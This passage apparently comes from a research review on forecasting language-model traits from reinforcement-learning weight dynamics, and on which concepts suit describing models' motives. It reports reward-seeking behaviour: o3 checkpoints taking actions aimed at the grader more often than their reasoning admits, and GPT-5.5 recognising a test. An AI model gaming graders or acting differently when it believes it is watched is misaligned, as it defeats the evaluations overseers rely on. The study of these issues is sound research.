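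The main pattern also moved almost in a straight line during training. A linear fit between its direction and the model's accuracy explained 91 per cent of the variation on average (R² = 0.914). Such a fit is easy to achieve when there are few checkpoints and each direction consists of thousands of numbers. Forecasts are better evidence, and Cai and colleagues predicted the pattern's later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 per cent. By jumping ahead along the predicted line, they made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96 per cent of the performance.

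Neither regularity appeared when models learned by imitating worked answers or a stronger model's outputs. Those methods changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Even within reinforcement learning, the weights moved less regularly in the attention layers than in the others, and the single pattern did slightly worse early in training. The abstract reports 8 models and 7 algorithms, while the introduction reports 13 and 10. Two of the abstract's 7 algorithms appear to be the imitation methods used for comparison.

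If the weights move steadily in one direction, the log-odds of a trait should also change steadily while the movement is small. The trait's frequency should then follow an S-curve, like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted to pass rates as a function of compute, and developers could measure the trait early and extrapolate. But the experiments measured only accuracy on reasoning problems. A misbehaviour could depend on one of the smaller patterns that the reduced model leaves out, even if omitting that pattern hardly changes the test scores.

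### What counts as a trait

Physicists use pressure and temperature because they appear in simple laws, whereas researchers have so far chosen traits because people worry about them. Measuring "sycophancy" or "cheating" requires a definition and a grader that recognises it, and a different definition can give a different trend, as Canale's survey showed for visual sycophancy. A broad label may also combine behaviours that training pushes in opposite directions, so the overall rate could stay constant while one of them grows.

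The same behaviour can also come from different motives. If a helpful model and a reward-seeking one give identical answers in training, they get identical rewards, so the rewards cannot favour either motive. How common each motive becomes then depends on how common it was at the start and on how the algorithm treats common and rare patterns. A forecast could therefore predict every visible trait correctly without identifying which motive had become dominant.

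Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would favour equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) uses the toy model to argue that developers should say whether a change in training targets a model's actions or its motives, and should be modest about predicting the effects of changes that target motives.

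Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps to detect reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but Højmark and colleagues found actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. A model could make that choice to help users or to satisfy whoever was running the test.

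Betley (2026) proposes a different vocabulary for describing language models in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. The term "cognitive pattern" comes from earlier work on how training selects motives, and means a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". For example, a cleaning robot might have a rule that makes it grab whatever it recognises as rubbish near the centre of its view. A pattern gains or loses influence depending on how training reinforces the actions it produces. Betley argues that good science often needs the right concepts first, that current concepts for language models are probably poor, and that better ones would match the way training works.

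This would address the problem of hidden motives, because two patterns can differ even if they produce the same answers. But the definition is so broad that it covers almost any computation in a network, from closing a bracket to planning a deception, and it doesn't specify where one pattern ends and the next begins. Patterns are also harder to measure than trait rates, which are easy to count. To measure a pattern's influence, researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what it would have done without the pattern. The pairs of invented documents are one such intervention, but they work only for patterns that depend on a belief researchers know how to change.
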